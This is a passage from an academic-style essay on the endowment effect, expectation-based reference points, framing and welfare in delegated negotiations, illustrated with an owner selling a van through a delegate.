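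Later replications gave conflicting results. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden, in a reassessment that shares the original article's title, also found no gap for mugs but found a persistent one for lotteries under the same procedures. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, could not replicate the absence of a gap for mugs.

Experience may weaken the effect, though apparently not within a single session, since the Cornell students' buying and selling prices stayed apart through all four rounds. In John List's 2003 study of sports-card collectors, inexperienced collectors showed the usual effect, but it was much smaller and statistically insignificant among experienced ones.

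The effect also appears when nobody has to state a price. Goette, Graeber and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points*, ran experiments with more than 1,000 people. In the baseline condition, participants received one of two objects at random and could swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half should have swapped, but only 38 percent did. Confusion about pricing can't explain that result. People seem, on average, to favour what they have just received, but researchers still disagree about why, and about when the effect disappears.

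### The reference point as an expectation

One explanation is that the mug owners expected to keep their mugs. In the model that Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, proposed, the reference point is what a person recently expected to get, whether or not they already have it. For a deal with two issues, such as price and payment date, the model is:

U = m₁(c₁) + m₂(c₂) + μ(m₁(c₁) − m₁(r₁)) + μ(m₂(c₂) − m₂(r₂))

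μ(z) = ηz, if z is at least 0

μ(z) = ηλz, if z is below 0

U is total utility, c₁ and c₂ are what the person gets on each issue, and r₁ and r₂ are what the person expected to get. The function m gives the value of an outcome apart from any comparison. The function μ (mu) adds the feeling of gain or loss, η (eta) sets how much that feeling matters, and λ is again the loss aversion coefficient. If the person was unsure what to expect, the model compares the outcome with each possibility and weights each comparison by the probability of that possibility.

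People judge outcomes against slightly out-of-date expectations. Someone who has long expected $100 and learns five minutes before it is due that it isn't coming will believe the news at once, but will still feel the missing money as a loss.

This account explains why a shopkeeper doesn't feel a loss when customers buy stock but does mind when a sale falls through. It also fits the sports-card result if experienced collectors expect to trade away what they acquire. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that Plott and Zeiler's procedures may have stopped participants from assuming they would keep their mugs. They offered both interpretations after the results were known, so neither tests the model. The model implies that an owner who has long planned to sell the van should feel little attachment to it, but may feel attached to the price they expect.

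Expectations can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose a shopper values a pair of shoes at $100, apart from any feelings of gain or loss, and has η = 1 and λ = 3, so that losses count twice as much as gains overall. A shopper who expects to buy the shoes will do so at any known price up to $200, because going without would feel like losing them. A shopper who expects not to buy them will buy only at $50 or less. At prices in between, the shopper carries out whichever plan they started with. Kőszegi and Rabin call such a plan a personal equilibrium.

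When nothing is uncertain, shoppers who choose the best plan they would actually carry out will buy only if the price is below $100, just as they would without loss aversion. But this requires them to choose their own expectations, and a principal who learns about the negotiation from a delegate's reports has much less control over what to expect.

### Tests with mixed results

Goette and colleagues report that early experiments supported the model but later results were weaker or contradicted it. In their own test, some participants faced a 50 percent chance that the experimenters would swap their object whatever the participants decided. Trying to keep the object risked losing it, while agreeing to swap removed the risk, so loss-averse people should have agreed to swap more often than in the baseline condition. On average, the forced-swap rule made almost no difference, lowering the rate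 of agreement by 0.4 percentage points.

The average seems to combine two opposite reactions. Goette and colleagues used participants' earlier ratings of other objects to estimate how each person weighed gains and losses, and classed 38 percent as gain-loving, with λ below 1. Under the forced-swap rule, loss-averse participants became more willing to swap and gain-loving ones less willing, as the model predicts for each group. The pattern held in the original experiment and a replication, but the finding relies on classifying people correctly from their ratings of unrelated objects.

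Other tests of whether expectations serve as reference points have had mixed results. Alladi and Cheung (2022), in *Price Expectations and Reference-Dependent Preferences*, asked mug owners for their selling prices while varying the price in a separate forced sale. Asking prices moved in the predicted direction by between 0.79 and 2.06 Australian dollars, but the difference was not statistically significant. Dreyfuss, Glicksohn and colleagues (2022), in *Deferred Acceptance with News Utility*, found more support in simulated school admissions with 500 people. Participants chose differently in step-by-step and all-at-once versions of the procedure, as a model based on expectations predicts, whereas a standard model predicts no difference.

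### When a provisional term feels owned

Suppose the delegate can get either of two deals for the van. Deal A pays $9,000 at once. Deal B pays $9,600 after a delay that the owner would give up $500 to avoid, so it is worth $100 more to the owner than Deal A.

If an owner begins to treat whichever option they hear about first as settled, the order of the delegate's reports decides the choice between A and B. An owner who hears about A first sees B as a $600 gain in price and a $500 loss from the delay. With losses doubled, moving to B scores 600 − 2 × 500 = −400, so the owner keeps A. An owner who hears about B first sees A as a $500 gain from avoiding the delay and a $600 loss in price. Moving to A scores 500 − 2 × 600 = −700, so this owner keeps B.

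| λ | Told first of A: score for moving to B | Told first of B: score for moving to A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −400 | −700 | Owner keeps whichever came first |
| 1.31 | −55 | −286 | Owner keeps whichever came first |
| 1 | +100 | −100 | Owner takes B either way |
| 0.8 | +200 | +20 | Owner takes whichever came second |

A principal prefers the deal reported first whenever λ is above 1.2. The average of 1.31 from the first section is just above that threshold. A gain-loving principal with λ at 0.8 switches to the newer deal each time, so a delegate can't assume that every principal will prefer the first.

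Keeping A costs the owner only $100 in this case, but it could cost more. With λ at 2, an owner attached to A would reject any later payment below $10,000. That includes a payment of $9,990, which is worth $490 more than A after subtracting the cost of the delay.

Knetsch found a similar pattern with goods in 1989. When he gave students a mug and then offered to swap it for a chocolate bar, 89 percent kept the mug. When he gave others the chocolate first, only 10 percent traded it for a mug. Among students who started with neither and chose between the two, 56 percent took the mug.

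Unlike those students, who had the goods in their hands, the van's owner has only a report. Kahneman and colleagues had the impression from informal pilot experiments that people became less attached to a good if they had only a chance of getting it, or a right to receive it later. A provisional term is usually both uncertain and in the future.

Kőszegi and Rabin's model gives a rough idea of how much certainty it takes. With the same η and λ as in the shoe example, both scores in the top row of the table double, and the choices stay the same. If the owner instead expects A with some probability and B otherwise, the owner chooses A only if that probability is above about 64 percent. Hearing "the buyer has agreed to pay at once" might make the owner that confident, but "the buyer is considering it" probably wouldn't.

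The effect also depends on the owner treating price and delay separately. Kahneman and colleagues point out that someone who swaps a $5 bill for $6 doesn't feel the loss of the $5, because the two amounts cancel. If the delay's only cost is $500 in rent for a parking space, the owner can subtract it from $9,600 and see that B is better. Subtracting is harder if the drawback is the worry of waiting for the money.

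Reporting both deals together removes the effect of order, but the owner still has to compare them with something. With λ at 2, A scores +1,000 and B scores +600 when judged against the dealer's $8,000, paid at once, so the owner prefers A. Judged against a target of $11,000 paid at once, A scores −4,000 and B scores −3,800, so the owner prefers B.

The other side can exploit attachment to provisional terms. Kőszegi and Rabin mention car dealers who promise a very low price and then raise it once the customer has got used to the idea of owning the car. The tactic can backfire if the new price looks too bad beside the promised one. A buyer could similarly offer the van's owner immediate payment early on, let the delegate report it, and later demand a lower price in return for still paying immediately. A delegate can make this harder by waiting until a term is firm before reporting it as won.

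### Preferences that change during bargaining

*Dynamic Valuation* (Curhan, Neale and Ross, 2004) provides more direct evidence, from people exchanging proposals. Participants played a student and a financial aid officer negotiating the terms of a loan. They liked proposals more after making or accepting them. The officers, but not the students, also thought less of proposals after receiving them from the other side. According to an abstract of the paper, both reactions depended partly on whether participants had rated the proposals beforehand or talked briefly before making offers.

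Curhan and colleagues attribute the increased liking to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes and actions conflict. People can reduce this discomfort by deciding that they like what they chose, so the effect needn't involve loss aversion. When a delegate negotiates, the delegate makes the proposals but the principal has to live with the deal. A human delegate might therefore recommend a package partly because it was their own idea, while the principal feels no such attachment.

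In *Endogenous Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining*, Gimpel tested whether being offered a feature, without owning it, changes how much people value it. In 2005, students bargained with a software agent over the rent for an apartment and whether it came with an elevator and a balcony. In one group, every offer from the agent included an elevator, and in another, none did. A second landlord then offered both groups the same contract, and the students said how much the rent would have to change to make up for losing each feature. Two more groups followed the same procedure, with the balcony in place of the elevator.

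| Offers during bargaining | Students | Average compensation for losing the elevator | Average compensation for losing the balcony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always an elevator | 13 | 12.9 | 10.7 |
| Never an elevator | 14 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Always a balcony | 7 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| Never a balcony | 8 | 15.2 | 3.9 |

Students asked for more to give up the feature that the agent had kept offering, even though it had never been theirs. The differences for the other feature were not significant. The experiment fits the provisional-terms case closely, but it produced only 42 usable results, and the students' answers did not affect what they earned. Some students might also have inferred from the repeated offers that apartments like this normally come with an elevator. *Preferences in Negotiations* (2007), Gimpel's later book, calls the pattern an attachment effect and traces it to the expectations that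 offers create.

If preferences change this way, a delegate who relies on the principal's original instructions may be acting on outdated preferences. Gimpel cites data from Inspire, an online negotiation system that records what users want before they bargain. Judged by those recorded preferences, 60.2 percent of the agreements could have been improved for one side without hurting the other. When the system proposed such improvements, only 20.8 percent of negotiators were willing to accept them.

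Gimpel suggests that the negotiators had become attached to terms they would now have to give up. But he notes that they may not have wanted to reopen the talks or admit that they could have done better. He recommends that such systems ask users about their preferences again before suggesting changes. If the attachment is temporary, he adds, it may be better to wait a good while before proposing an improvement. A delegate who waits, however, risks losing a buyer who won't.

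### Contracts as reference points

Signing a contract does not always settle what each side expects. In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Hart and Moore (2008) consider contracts that leave something open, such as a price the parties will fix later within a range. They assume each side feels entitled to the best outcome the contract allows. A side that gets less feels aggrieved and may respond by shading, which means keeping to the letter of the contract while withholding effort or goodwill. An aggrieved wedding caterer, for example, might skimp on the cake's ingredients or refuse to discuss last-minute worries.

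In the model, a side's aggrievement is the difference between the best payoff the contract permits it and the payoff it gets. Shading costs the other side θ (theta) times that amount, with θ between 0 and 1. Suppose a firm's delegate signs a supply contract that lets the firm choose any price from $90 to $110 per unit. If the firm chooses $90, the supplier gets $20 less than the best permitted price. With θ at 0.5, shading costs the firm $10 per unit, which raises its total cost to $100 per unit. A fixed price of $95 would have been better for both sides, although the firm might well rate the $90 price higher at first.

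*Contracts as Reference Points* (Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, 2011) tested the theory in a laboratory market. Buyers chose between a rigid contract with a single price and a flexible one that let them pick a price from a range later. Sellers competed in an auction for each contract. After the buyer set the price, the seller could pay 5 points to lower the quality, which reduced the product's value to the buyer from 140 points to 100. Flexibility was useful because the seller's costs rose sharply a fifth of the time, which made trade under a rigid contract impossible.

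Sellers often paid to lower quality, or "shaded", under flexible contracts but almost never did so under rigid ones. If sellers had been purely selfish, they would never have shaded, and buyers should always have preferred flexible contracts. Buyers paid more under flexible contracts when costs were low, yet they still earned more from rigid ones. Sellers who received a larger share of the gains were therefore more likely to retaliate, apparently because their contracts had let them hope for even more. Shading declined when Fehr and colleagues narrowed the range of permitted prices.

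The result also depended on how the contract's terms were set. Without competition between sellers, shading became common even under rigid contracts. In *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition*, the same researchers conclude that a contract works as a reference point only when its terms come from a competitive process. A supplier may accept a low fixed price from an open tender but resent the same price if the firm's delegate imposed it.

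These experiments concern binding contracts, but a delegate's progress report can leave a price open in much the same way. An owner who hears that the van will fetch "between $9,000 and $10,500" may feel entitled to the top figure, as Hart and Moore assume, and be disappointed with $10,000. On Kőszegi and Rabin's account, the disappointment should depend on how likely the owner thought each price was, so an owner who had expected about $9,500 might be pleased with $10,000.

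## Whether the principal has a verdict that holds in every frame

The owner can be pleased or disappointed with $10,000 for the van, depending on what the delegate's reports suggested it would fetch. A delegate who wants to respect the owner's judgment therefore has to decide which judgment to respect. The owner's true verdict, if there is one, is the judgment that should count as the owner's own when frames lead to different judgments.

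An argument that such a verdict exists, and that a delegate could find it, has three premises:

- The terms of the deal are the same in every frame.
- A verdict on a deal should depend only on its terms.
- If a principal would make the same judgment in every frame, that judgment is the true verdict.

If all three are true, the delegate can vary the comparison, keep the judgments that don't change, and attribute the rest to framing.

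### Are the terms really the same?

In standard economics, a choice problem is a set A of available options. *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (Salant and Rubinstein, 2008) adds a frame f, which is information that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. A person's behaviour is then a function c(A, f) that picks an option from A for each frame. For the van, A might contain the $9,000 sale and the dealer's $8,000 offer, while f is the comparison figure in the delegate's report.

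Not everything that varies alongside the options is a frame. Salant and Rubinstein give the example of a matchmaker who chooses from the same group of men for two different women. The matchmaker faces two different problems, because the same man with a different woman is a different outcome. Similarly, Goldin and Reck (2018) point out in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* that someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer isn't showing a framing effect, because the season changes what the person wants.

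By this test, the neighbour's $9,500 is a frame only if the owner learns nothing relevant from it, for example because the owner already knew the price.

A deeper difficulty is deciding whether two options are the same. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, imagine a cafeteria customer, Joe, who takes cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when fruit is at the front. Joe's choices conflict only if cake at the front is the same option as cake at the back. Following the economist Michael Bacharach, they argue that decision theory can't settle this, because theorists decide for themselves how to divide the world into options. The problem is smaller for a negotiated deal, since a contract lists the price, date and conditions, and the principal can say beforehand whether anything else matters.

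### Why consistency doesn't identify the right answer

The premise that a verdict should depend only on the terms is plausible if only the terms will affect the principal. The main reason to doubt it is that feelings of gain and loss might also count. But even a principal who accepts the premise can conclude only that two conflicting judgments of the same terms can't both be right.

In the mug experiments, the median seller valued a mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12. Infante and colleagues argue that owning the mug, rather than being free to choose it, is not a good reason to value it more than twice as much, but that this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. They make the same point about a field experiment in which workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. Workers were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most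 were presumably hungrier. The hour of the choice seems irrelevant to what someone should eat a week later, but that doesn't show whether the healthy or the unhealthy snack is the better choice.

In some cases the right answer is fairly clear. Consumers often fail to choose the cheapest of several energy tariffs. Infante and colleagues accept that economists can reasonably call this a mistake, because the energy is the same and people would rather pay less for it. A choice between $9,000 and $8,000 for the van, with all other terms equal, is similar. A choice between a quick sale and a higher price is closer to the choice of snack, because no objective scale combines speed and price.

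### When agreement misleads

Economists traditionally infer people's preferences from all of their choices. Goldin and Reck replace this with a weaker assumption, the consistency principle, under which a choice reveals a preference only if the person would make it in every frame. The principle still fails when someone makes the same mistake in every frame.

Their example combines default options with impatience. Some people take whichever payment is the default. Others ignore the default but give too much weight to getting money today. For an impatient person choosing between a smaller sum y₀ now and a larger sum y₁ one period later, the rules are:

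The person chooses to wait if y₀/y₁ < βδ

The person would be better off waiting if y₀/y₁ < δ

The ordinary discount for one period's delay is δ (delta). The extra discount on anything that isn't immediate is β (beta), which is below 1 for an impatient person. Suppose the van's owner can have $9,000 today or $9,600 in a month, with δ at 0.98 and β at 0.9. The ratio of the two sums, 0.9375, is above βδ (0.882), so the owner takes the $9,000. But the ratio is below δ, so the $9,600 is better by the owner's own long-term standard. Changing the default wouldn't reveal this mistake, because the owner ignores defaults.

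Asking about payments in one month and in two months would reveal it, since neither payment is immediate and β drops out of the comparison. How informative agreement is therefore depends on the range of frames tested. A delegate can also cause a mistake that none of the comparisons reveals. If the delegate's report gives the wrong payment date, the owner may wrongly endorse the deal whether comparing it with the dealer's offer, the neighbour's price or the target.

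Salant and Rubinstein show that agreement across frames can also reflect how a person chooses as well as what the person prefers. Suppose an owner always notices offers in the same order and, when busy, considers only the first. If the owner prefers the first offer, the choice is the same however busy the owner is. If the owner prefers the other one, the choice depends on how much time there is. An observer who keeps only the choices that never change will rank one offer above another only when the owner both prefers it and notices it earlier. Swapping the order of preference and the order of attention would produce the same ranking, even though only the order of preference expresses what the owner wants.

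A principal whose verdicts differ between frames may still have stable preferences. In another of their examples, a consumer multiplies a fixed weight for each product by the number of advertisements for it and picks the product with the highest result. With enough advertising, any product can win, so no choice holds in every frame, even though the weights never change. To recover the weights, an observer has to know both what the consumer chooses and how the consumer decides.

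### Keeping only the choices that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond revealed preference*, base a standard of welfare only on where a person's choices agree. Roughly, one option is unambiguously chosen over another if the person never picks the second when the first is available. Under weak assumptions this relation has no cycles, so it can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Bernheim and Rangel show that it is also the most discerning standard that never overrules a person's choices.

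The $9,000 sale of the van is unambiguously better than the dealer's $8,000 offer if the owner would never choose the dealer's offer over it, whatever comparison the delegate mentions. If one person had both of the median valuations of the mug, the mug would be unambiguously better than any sum below $3.12 and worse than any sum above $7.12. The standard would not rank the mug against sums between those two prices, and Bernheim and Rangel accept that.

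They also suggest discarding choices made when something impaired the person's ability to take in information or carry out a decision. Bernheim later proposed a narrower test, which the philosopher Johanna Thoma describes. Under this test, a choice is a mistake if it rests on a description of the options that conflicts with information the person already has, and if the person would otherwise have chosen differently. An owner who overlooks the payment date in the contract might meet it, but one who only feels worse after a reminder of the neighbour's price would not.

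### What 80 percent and 50 percent can reveal

Most principals see a deal in only one frame, so nobody can observe directly whether their judgment would survive another. Goldin and Reck show how to estimate this for a group. In an invented example, many principals receive reports on similar deals. A random half see a flattering comparison, and 80 percent of them endorse the deal. The other half see a harsh comparison, and 50 percent endorse it. The method needs four assumptions:

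- The comparison doesn't change which answer a principal really prefers (frame separability).
- The two groups would respond alike if they saw the same comparison (frame exogeneity).
- A principal who would give the same answer under both comparisons really prefers that answer (the consistency principle).
- The comparison pushes everyone the same way, so the flattering one never turns a yes into a no (frame monotonicity).

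Under these assumptions, anyone who endorses the deal despite the harsh comparison would also endorse it under the flattering one. Anyone who rejects it despite the flattering comparison would also reject it under the harsh one. This gives the size of every group:

| | Would endorse under the harsh comparison | Would reject under the harsh comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Would endorse under the flattering comparison | 50% | 30% |
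| Would reject under the flattering comparison | 0% | 20% |

The consistent principals are the 50 percent who would always endorse and the 20 percent who would always reject, or 70 percent in all. With H for the endorsement rate under the harsh comparison and F for the rate under the flattering one, the share of consistent principals who endorse is:

H / (H + 1 − F) = 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.20) ≈ 0.71

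Averaging the two rates gives 65 percent instead of 71, and the difference can change the outcome. Suppose the principal is a cooperative whose members must approve a contract by a two-thirds majority, and half the members see each comparison. The contract fails with 65 percent, although 71 percent of the members whose votes don't depend on the comparison support it. Goldin and Reck make this point about referendums, where splitting the wording evenly moves the result towards 50 percent.

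Suppose the comparison pushes everyone the same way. Of the 80 percent who endorse the deal under the flattering comparison, only five in eight would still endorse it under the harsh one, whereas everyone who endorses it under the harsh comparison would also do so under the flattering one. A delegate who wants a lasting endorsement therefore learns more by presenting the deal with the harsh comparison.

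### The remaining 30 percent

The formula doesn't show what the other 30 percent prefer. The share of all principals who really prefer the deal could be anywhere from 50 percent, if none of that group do, to 80 percent, if all of them do. The 71 percent figure applies to everyone only if principals' preferences are unrelated to whether the comparison sways them.

It is often doubtful that principals whose verdict holds in every frame view the deal as the others do. People may think harder when more is at stake, so principals who would suffer badly from the deal might resist a flattering comparison, while those who mildly favour it go along with whatever they read. The consistent principals would then be less favourable to the deal than the rest. Goldin and Reck found a similar pattern in data on pension enrolment, where employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely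 to prefer enrolling.

One way to learn about the 30 percent is to change how easily the comparison influences people without changing what they want. Suppose the figures of 80 and 50 percent came from principals in a hurry, and that similar principals with plenty of time endorse the deal at rates of 70 and 60 percent. Extra time then makes another 20 percent consistent, and half of these endorse the deal, which is less than the 71 percent figure would suggest. Only 10 percent remain unsettled, so the share of all principals who prefer the deal must lie between 60 and 70 percent.

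The estimates are much weaker if some principals react the opposite way, perhaps because they distrust a delegate who oversells a deal and trust one who is blunt about it. The table shows what would then follow from the original figures of 80 and 50 percent.

| Principals who react the opposite way | Consistent principals | Consistent principals who endorse |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 71% |
| 10% | 50% | 80% |
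| 20% | 30% | 100% |

So at least 71 percent of the consistent group prefer the deal, but that group may be small. Without knowing how many principals react the opposite way, an observer can conclude only that between 30 and 100 percent of all principals prefer the deal, even though at least half endorse it under each comparison.

The method also fails if delegates choose the comparison to suit the deal. If they save flattering figures for weak deals, the two groups are no longer judging similar terms. Some philosophers and psychologists would count only the consistent 70 percent, because they think people whose answers depend on the frame have no preference that ought to count.

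### Which frame might deserve priority

Another approach is to pick one frame and treat the judgment it produces as the true verdict. The walk-away price is the strongest candidate when the principal is deciding whether to endorse a deal, because it represents what happens if the principal says no. But it is too low a standard for judging how good a deal is, and it can shift with the frame when the alternative is to keep the van.

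A standard that the principal sets beforehand has a different advantage, since neither the principal nor the delegate can adjust it to make the result look better. But the principal also chose this standard in some frame. An owner who writes down $11,000 after weeks of seeing the $12,000 advertisement might have written $9,500 after a visit to the dealer. An early standard is useful as a rule the owner agrees to follow, but it isn't necessarily what the owner thinks. The owner may also have good reason to drop it if the market changes during the talks.

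The principal might instead use whichever comparison best predicts how the deal will feel later. If the owner will walk past the neighbour's van every morning, the best comparison could be the neighbour's $9,500. But reports of later satisfaction also depend on frames. Infante and colleagues cite research by David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman in which people's judgments of their overall life satisfaction depended on which part of life they were focusing on. A survey that mentions the neighbour could produce the dissatisfaction it is meant to measure. Bernheim also argues that attempts to measure well-being directly face serious conceptual difficulties.

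Requiring agreement across frames avoids choosing one frame, but somebody still has to decide which frames to include. Adding a frame can remove a ranking but never create one. Suppose the delegate mentions a collector who once paid $60,000 for a similar van, and the owner indignantly refuses $9,000 and ends up with the dealer's $8,000. If this frame is included, the $9,000 sale no longer beats the dealer's offer in every frame. Most people would want to exclude the collector story, but that requires a judgment about which influences are legitimate, which can't be derived from agreement across frames.

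When a deal is about price alone, these standards conflict less than they seem to, because the sale ranks above the dealer's offer under any fixed reference point. The owner can therefore reach a firm verdict on whether to take the sale, but none of the four standards yields a single rating that the owner would have to accept.

### The case that there is nothing to recover

Infante and colleagues doubt that there is generally a true verdict behind conflicting ones. They criticise preference purification, the attempt to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on without errors of reasoning. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudging" people towards better choices, describe errors as decisions people would not have made if they had paid full attention and had complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

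According to Infante and colleagues, looking for a hidden preference behind a person's changing choices treats the person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Their example is Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front. They ask what would happen if he had perfect intelligence, memory and self-control but otherwise the same feelings. He would know everything about the health effects of fruit and the pleasure of cake, but he might still find that neither is better overall, feel drawn to whichever is at the front and take it. Infante and colleagues can find no principle of sound reasoning that he would violate. If they are right, Joe's changing choices don't show that he has made a mistake, and a planner has no hidden preference to discover.

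Reflection may not settle the matter either. The statistician Leonard Savage considered two pairs of gambles devised by the economist Maurice Allais. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 percent chance of $500,000. These choices violated his own theory of rational choice. He redescribed the gambles as lottery tickets, asked himself a simpler question about them, and decided that his second preference had been an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this reasoning, but they see no reason to think it leads to the only correct answer. A different question might have led him to give up the first preference instead.

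In 2001, Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a method that is especially relevant to delegates. They consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, removes loss aversion and the distorted weighting of probabilities, and uses what remains to choose. For the van, removing loss aversion means setting λ to 1, but the sale's rating still depends on the reference point.

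Infante and colleagues accept that a doctor may reconcile a patient's conflicting answers to reach a decision. They compare this to an economist who assigns one address to a worker with two homes because the model requires it. They object to the further claim that the patient had the reconciled preferences all along. A delegate could likewise combine an owner's conflicting answers into one instruction, as long as the delegate doesn't describe it as what the owner truly wanted.

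### Joe in the cafeteria and Joe at the mirror

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose work Infante and colleagues also criticised, replied that purified preferences don't require an inner agent. In Hausman's version of the cafeteria, Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. These ordinary facts are enough to conclude that health matters more to him than sweets and he would prefer the fruit if he were thinking clearly. Hausman also suggested using experiments that present the options without bias to find out what people prefer.

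Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that the example works only because it treats one side of Joe as the real one. Their Joe values both his health and small pleasures, and thinks it is good to make resolutions but also to be spontaneous sometimes. He regrets the cake when he sees his waistline in the mirror, but he might have regretted the fruit just as much if he had brought too little money to the cafeteria to buy cake. Asking Joe which setting shows his true self doesn't help, because his answer may depend on where he is when asked.

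They also doubt that an unbiased setting exists. In what psychologists call preference reversal, people choose one option over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down. Neither choosing nor pricing is obviously the biased method. An owner might choose an immediate sale over a later, larger payment, yet put a higher value on the later payment when pricing each separately.

Hausman's answer is stronger when the owner consistently regrets only one of the choices. If the owner regrets refusing $9,000 in every later mood and never regrets accepting it, a delegate has good evidence that the refusal was a mistake, whether or not the owner has an inner agent. The reply from Infante and colleagues is strongest when the regrets conflict, as they easily can when a deal has several issues.

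### Coherence without an inner agent

A more recent defence of purification relies on structural rationality, a notion that the philosopher John Broome developed. A person is structurally rational if their beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, however they came about. Purified preferences are then the ones the person would have if their attitudes fitted together but had otherwise changed as little as possible. This definition doesn't require any part of the mind to contain those preferences already.

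Suppose an owner intends to pay off a loan this month and believes this requires a $10,000 sale, yet intends to sell for $9,000. These attitudes conflict, and a delegate can point this out without any theory of the owner's inner self. But the owner could restore coherence either by refusing the sale or by giving up the plan to repay the loan, and the two changes seem equally small. Under the defence, outside evidence about what is generally good for people can break such ties. But if the delegate breaks the tie by deciding that repaying debt is usually wise, part of the verdict comes from the delegate.

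Framing poses a further problem for this approach. An owner who is pleased on Monday after hearing about the dealer and disappointed on Wednesday after hearing about the neighbour may hold coherent attitudes on each day. The delegate needs a rule that attitudes should also be consistent over time to find a fault. Even then, the owner could satisfy the rule by revising either day's rating.

### Conflicting verdicts without a mistake

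Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, accepts much of the criticism of purification but not the conclusion that economists should stop ranking options. If true preferences were in people's minds, every framing effect would mean that someone had acted against their own better judgment, which is implausible. If true preferences are only what people would prefer under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what people want now. For example, a person who knew everything might have no wish to read, but that is no guide to whether someone with limited knowledge should.

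Thoma starts instead from people's basic desires about the features of an option, such as price, speed and certainty. These desires are often vague, and there may be several permissible ways to weigh them. Someone whose choices conflict across settings may therefore not have made a mistake, because the setting may lead them to use a different permissible weighting. When choices agree across settings, it is probably because one option is better on any permissible weighting. This gives Bernheim and Rangel's standard a justification that doesn't depend on an inner agent.

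The previous section's choice between $9,000 at once (Deal A) and $9,600 after a delay (Deal B) illustrates this. In the example, the delay cost exactly $500, but a real owner might find any figure from $400 to $700 reasonable. Since B pays $600 more, either choice would be permissible, and an owner whose choice depends on which deal came first hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

Choices alone don't always reveal the limits of what is permissible, though. An owner attached to Deal A might also refuse $9,990 after the delay, even though the extra $990 is more than any cost the owner considers reasonable for the delay. Unless the owner had misread the terms, Bernheim and Rangel's standard would leave those two deals unranked as well. The delegate has to ask what the owner thinks the delay is worth to see that this refusal is different. The delegate can then correct the owner's choice by the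 owner's own standards, though Thoma acknowledges that this is still a mild form of paternalism. People who think that others should be free to misjudge their own good may also think they should be free to choose poor means to it.

Robert Sugden, one of Infante's co-authors, would avoid ranking outcomes and ask only whether people have more opportunities to choose. With Infante and Lecouteux, he suggests treating citizens as principals and public officials as their agents. Citizens who know that their choices depend on context might still want their agents to respect those choices. An owner could want the same from a delegate, but would have less reason to if the delegate had picked the comparison to win the owner's approval.

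Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends the view that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences, including against the objection about inner agents. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2025), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, find no consensus on how to infer welfare from conflicting choices, and argue that theorists should state the values behind their methods. They argue that deciding in advance what welfare consists of can violate normative individualism, roughly the principle that people's own judgments should determine what is good for them. They propose "consumer autonomy", a weaker form of the usual deference to consumers' choices that leaves room to correct errors.

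A delegate who claims to know the principal's true verdict faces the same choice of values. Calling the owner content because $9,000 beats the dealer's offer gives priority to the alternative, while calling the owner disappointed because that amount misses the $11,000 target gives priority to an earlier hope. The owner can check either claim only if the delegate says which standard it uses.

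## Whether feelings of gain and loss should count

If an owner hoped for $11,000 and is disappointed with $9,000, the disappointment might be a real drawback of the deal, like a late payment, or it might be a mistake that anyone judging the deal on the owner's behalf should ignore.

The main reason to count the disappointment is that it is unpleasant, and a deal is supposed to leave the principal better off. The main reason to ignore it is that it comes from a figure that makes no difference to what the owner can do with the money. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) describe feelings such as regret and frustration as secondary consequences of a choice. They argue that if these count, a person whose preference changes with the frame isn't necessarily inconsistent. But they add that such feelings may change on reflection. A shopper who is pleased to save $5 on a $15 item may be less pleased when she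 realises that she wouldn't make the same effort to save $10 on a $200 purchase.

Some frames affect only the choice, while others also affect how the outcome feels. Describing lung cancer treatments by survival or by mortality can change which one people choose, but is unlikely to change what it is like to undergo the treatment. Kahneman and Tversky contrast this with a $50 payment that can be seen as a loss or as the price of insurance. In a study they cite, 80 percent of people preferred a 25 percent chance of losing $200 to a certain loss of $50, but only 35 percent refused to pay $50 for insurance against the same risk. People who see the $50 as the price of protection probably also feel better about having paid it. A comparison figure can also have a lasting effect on how an owner feels about a sale, if the owner keeps thinking about the figure afterward.

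### A model that leaves the question open

Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, represent the disagreement with a single number. In their model, a person spends a fixed income on an amount x of one good, at price p, and on everything else, y. The person chooses whatever gives the highest decision utility:

decision utility = u(x) + y + v(x, r)

Here u(x) is the value of the good itself, and v(x, r) is the feeling of gain or loss from comparing x with the reference point r. How well off the person really is depends on a slightly different sum:

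welfare = u(x) + y + πv(x, r)

The parameter π (pi) is 1 if feelings of gain and loss count and 0 if they are a bias. Reck and Seibold treat the choice of π as a value judgment, so they work out the results for both values.

The version of v that researchers often use in applied work is simple loss aversion:

v(x, r) = Λ(x − r), if x is at or below r

v(x, r) = 0, if x is above r

Λ (capital lambda) is the extra weight on each unit of shortfall. When x is an amount of money, a Λ of 1 corresponds to the λ of 2 in the van examples.

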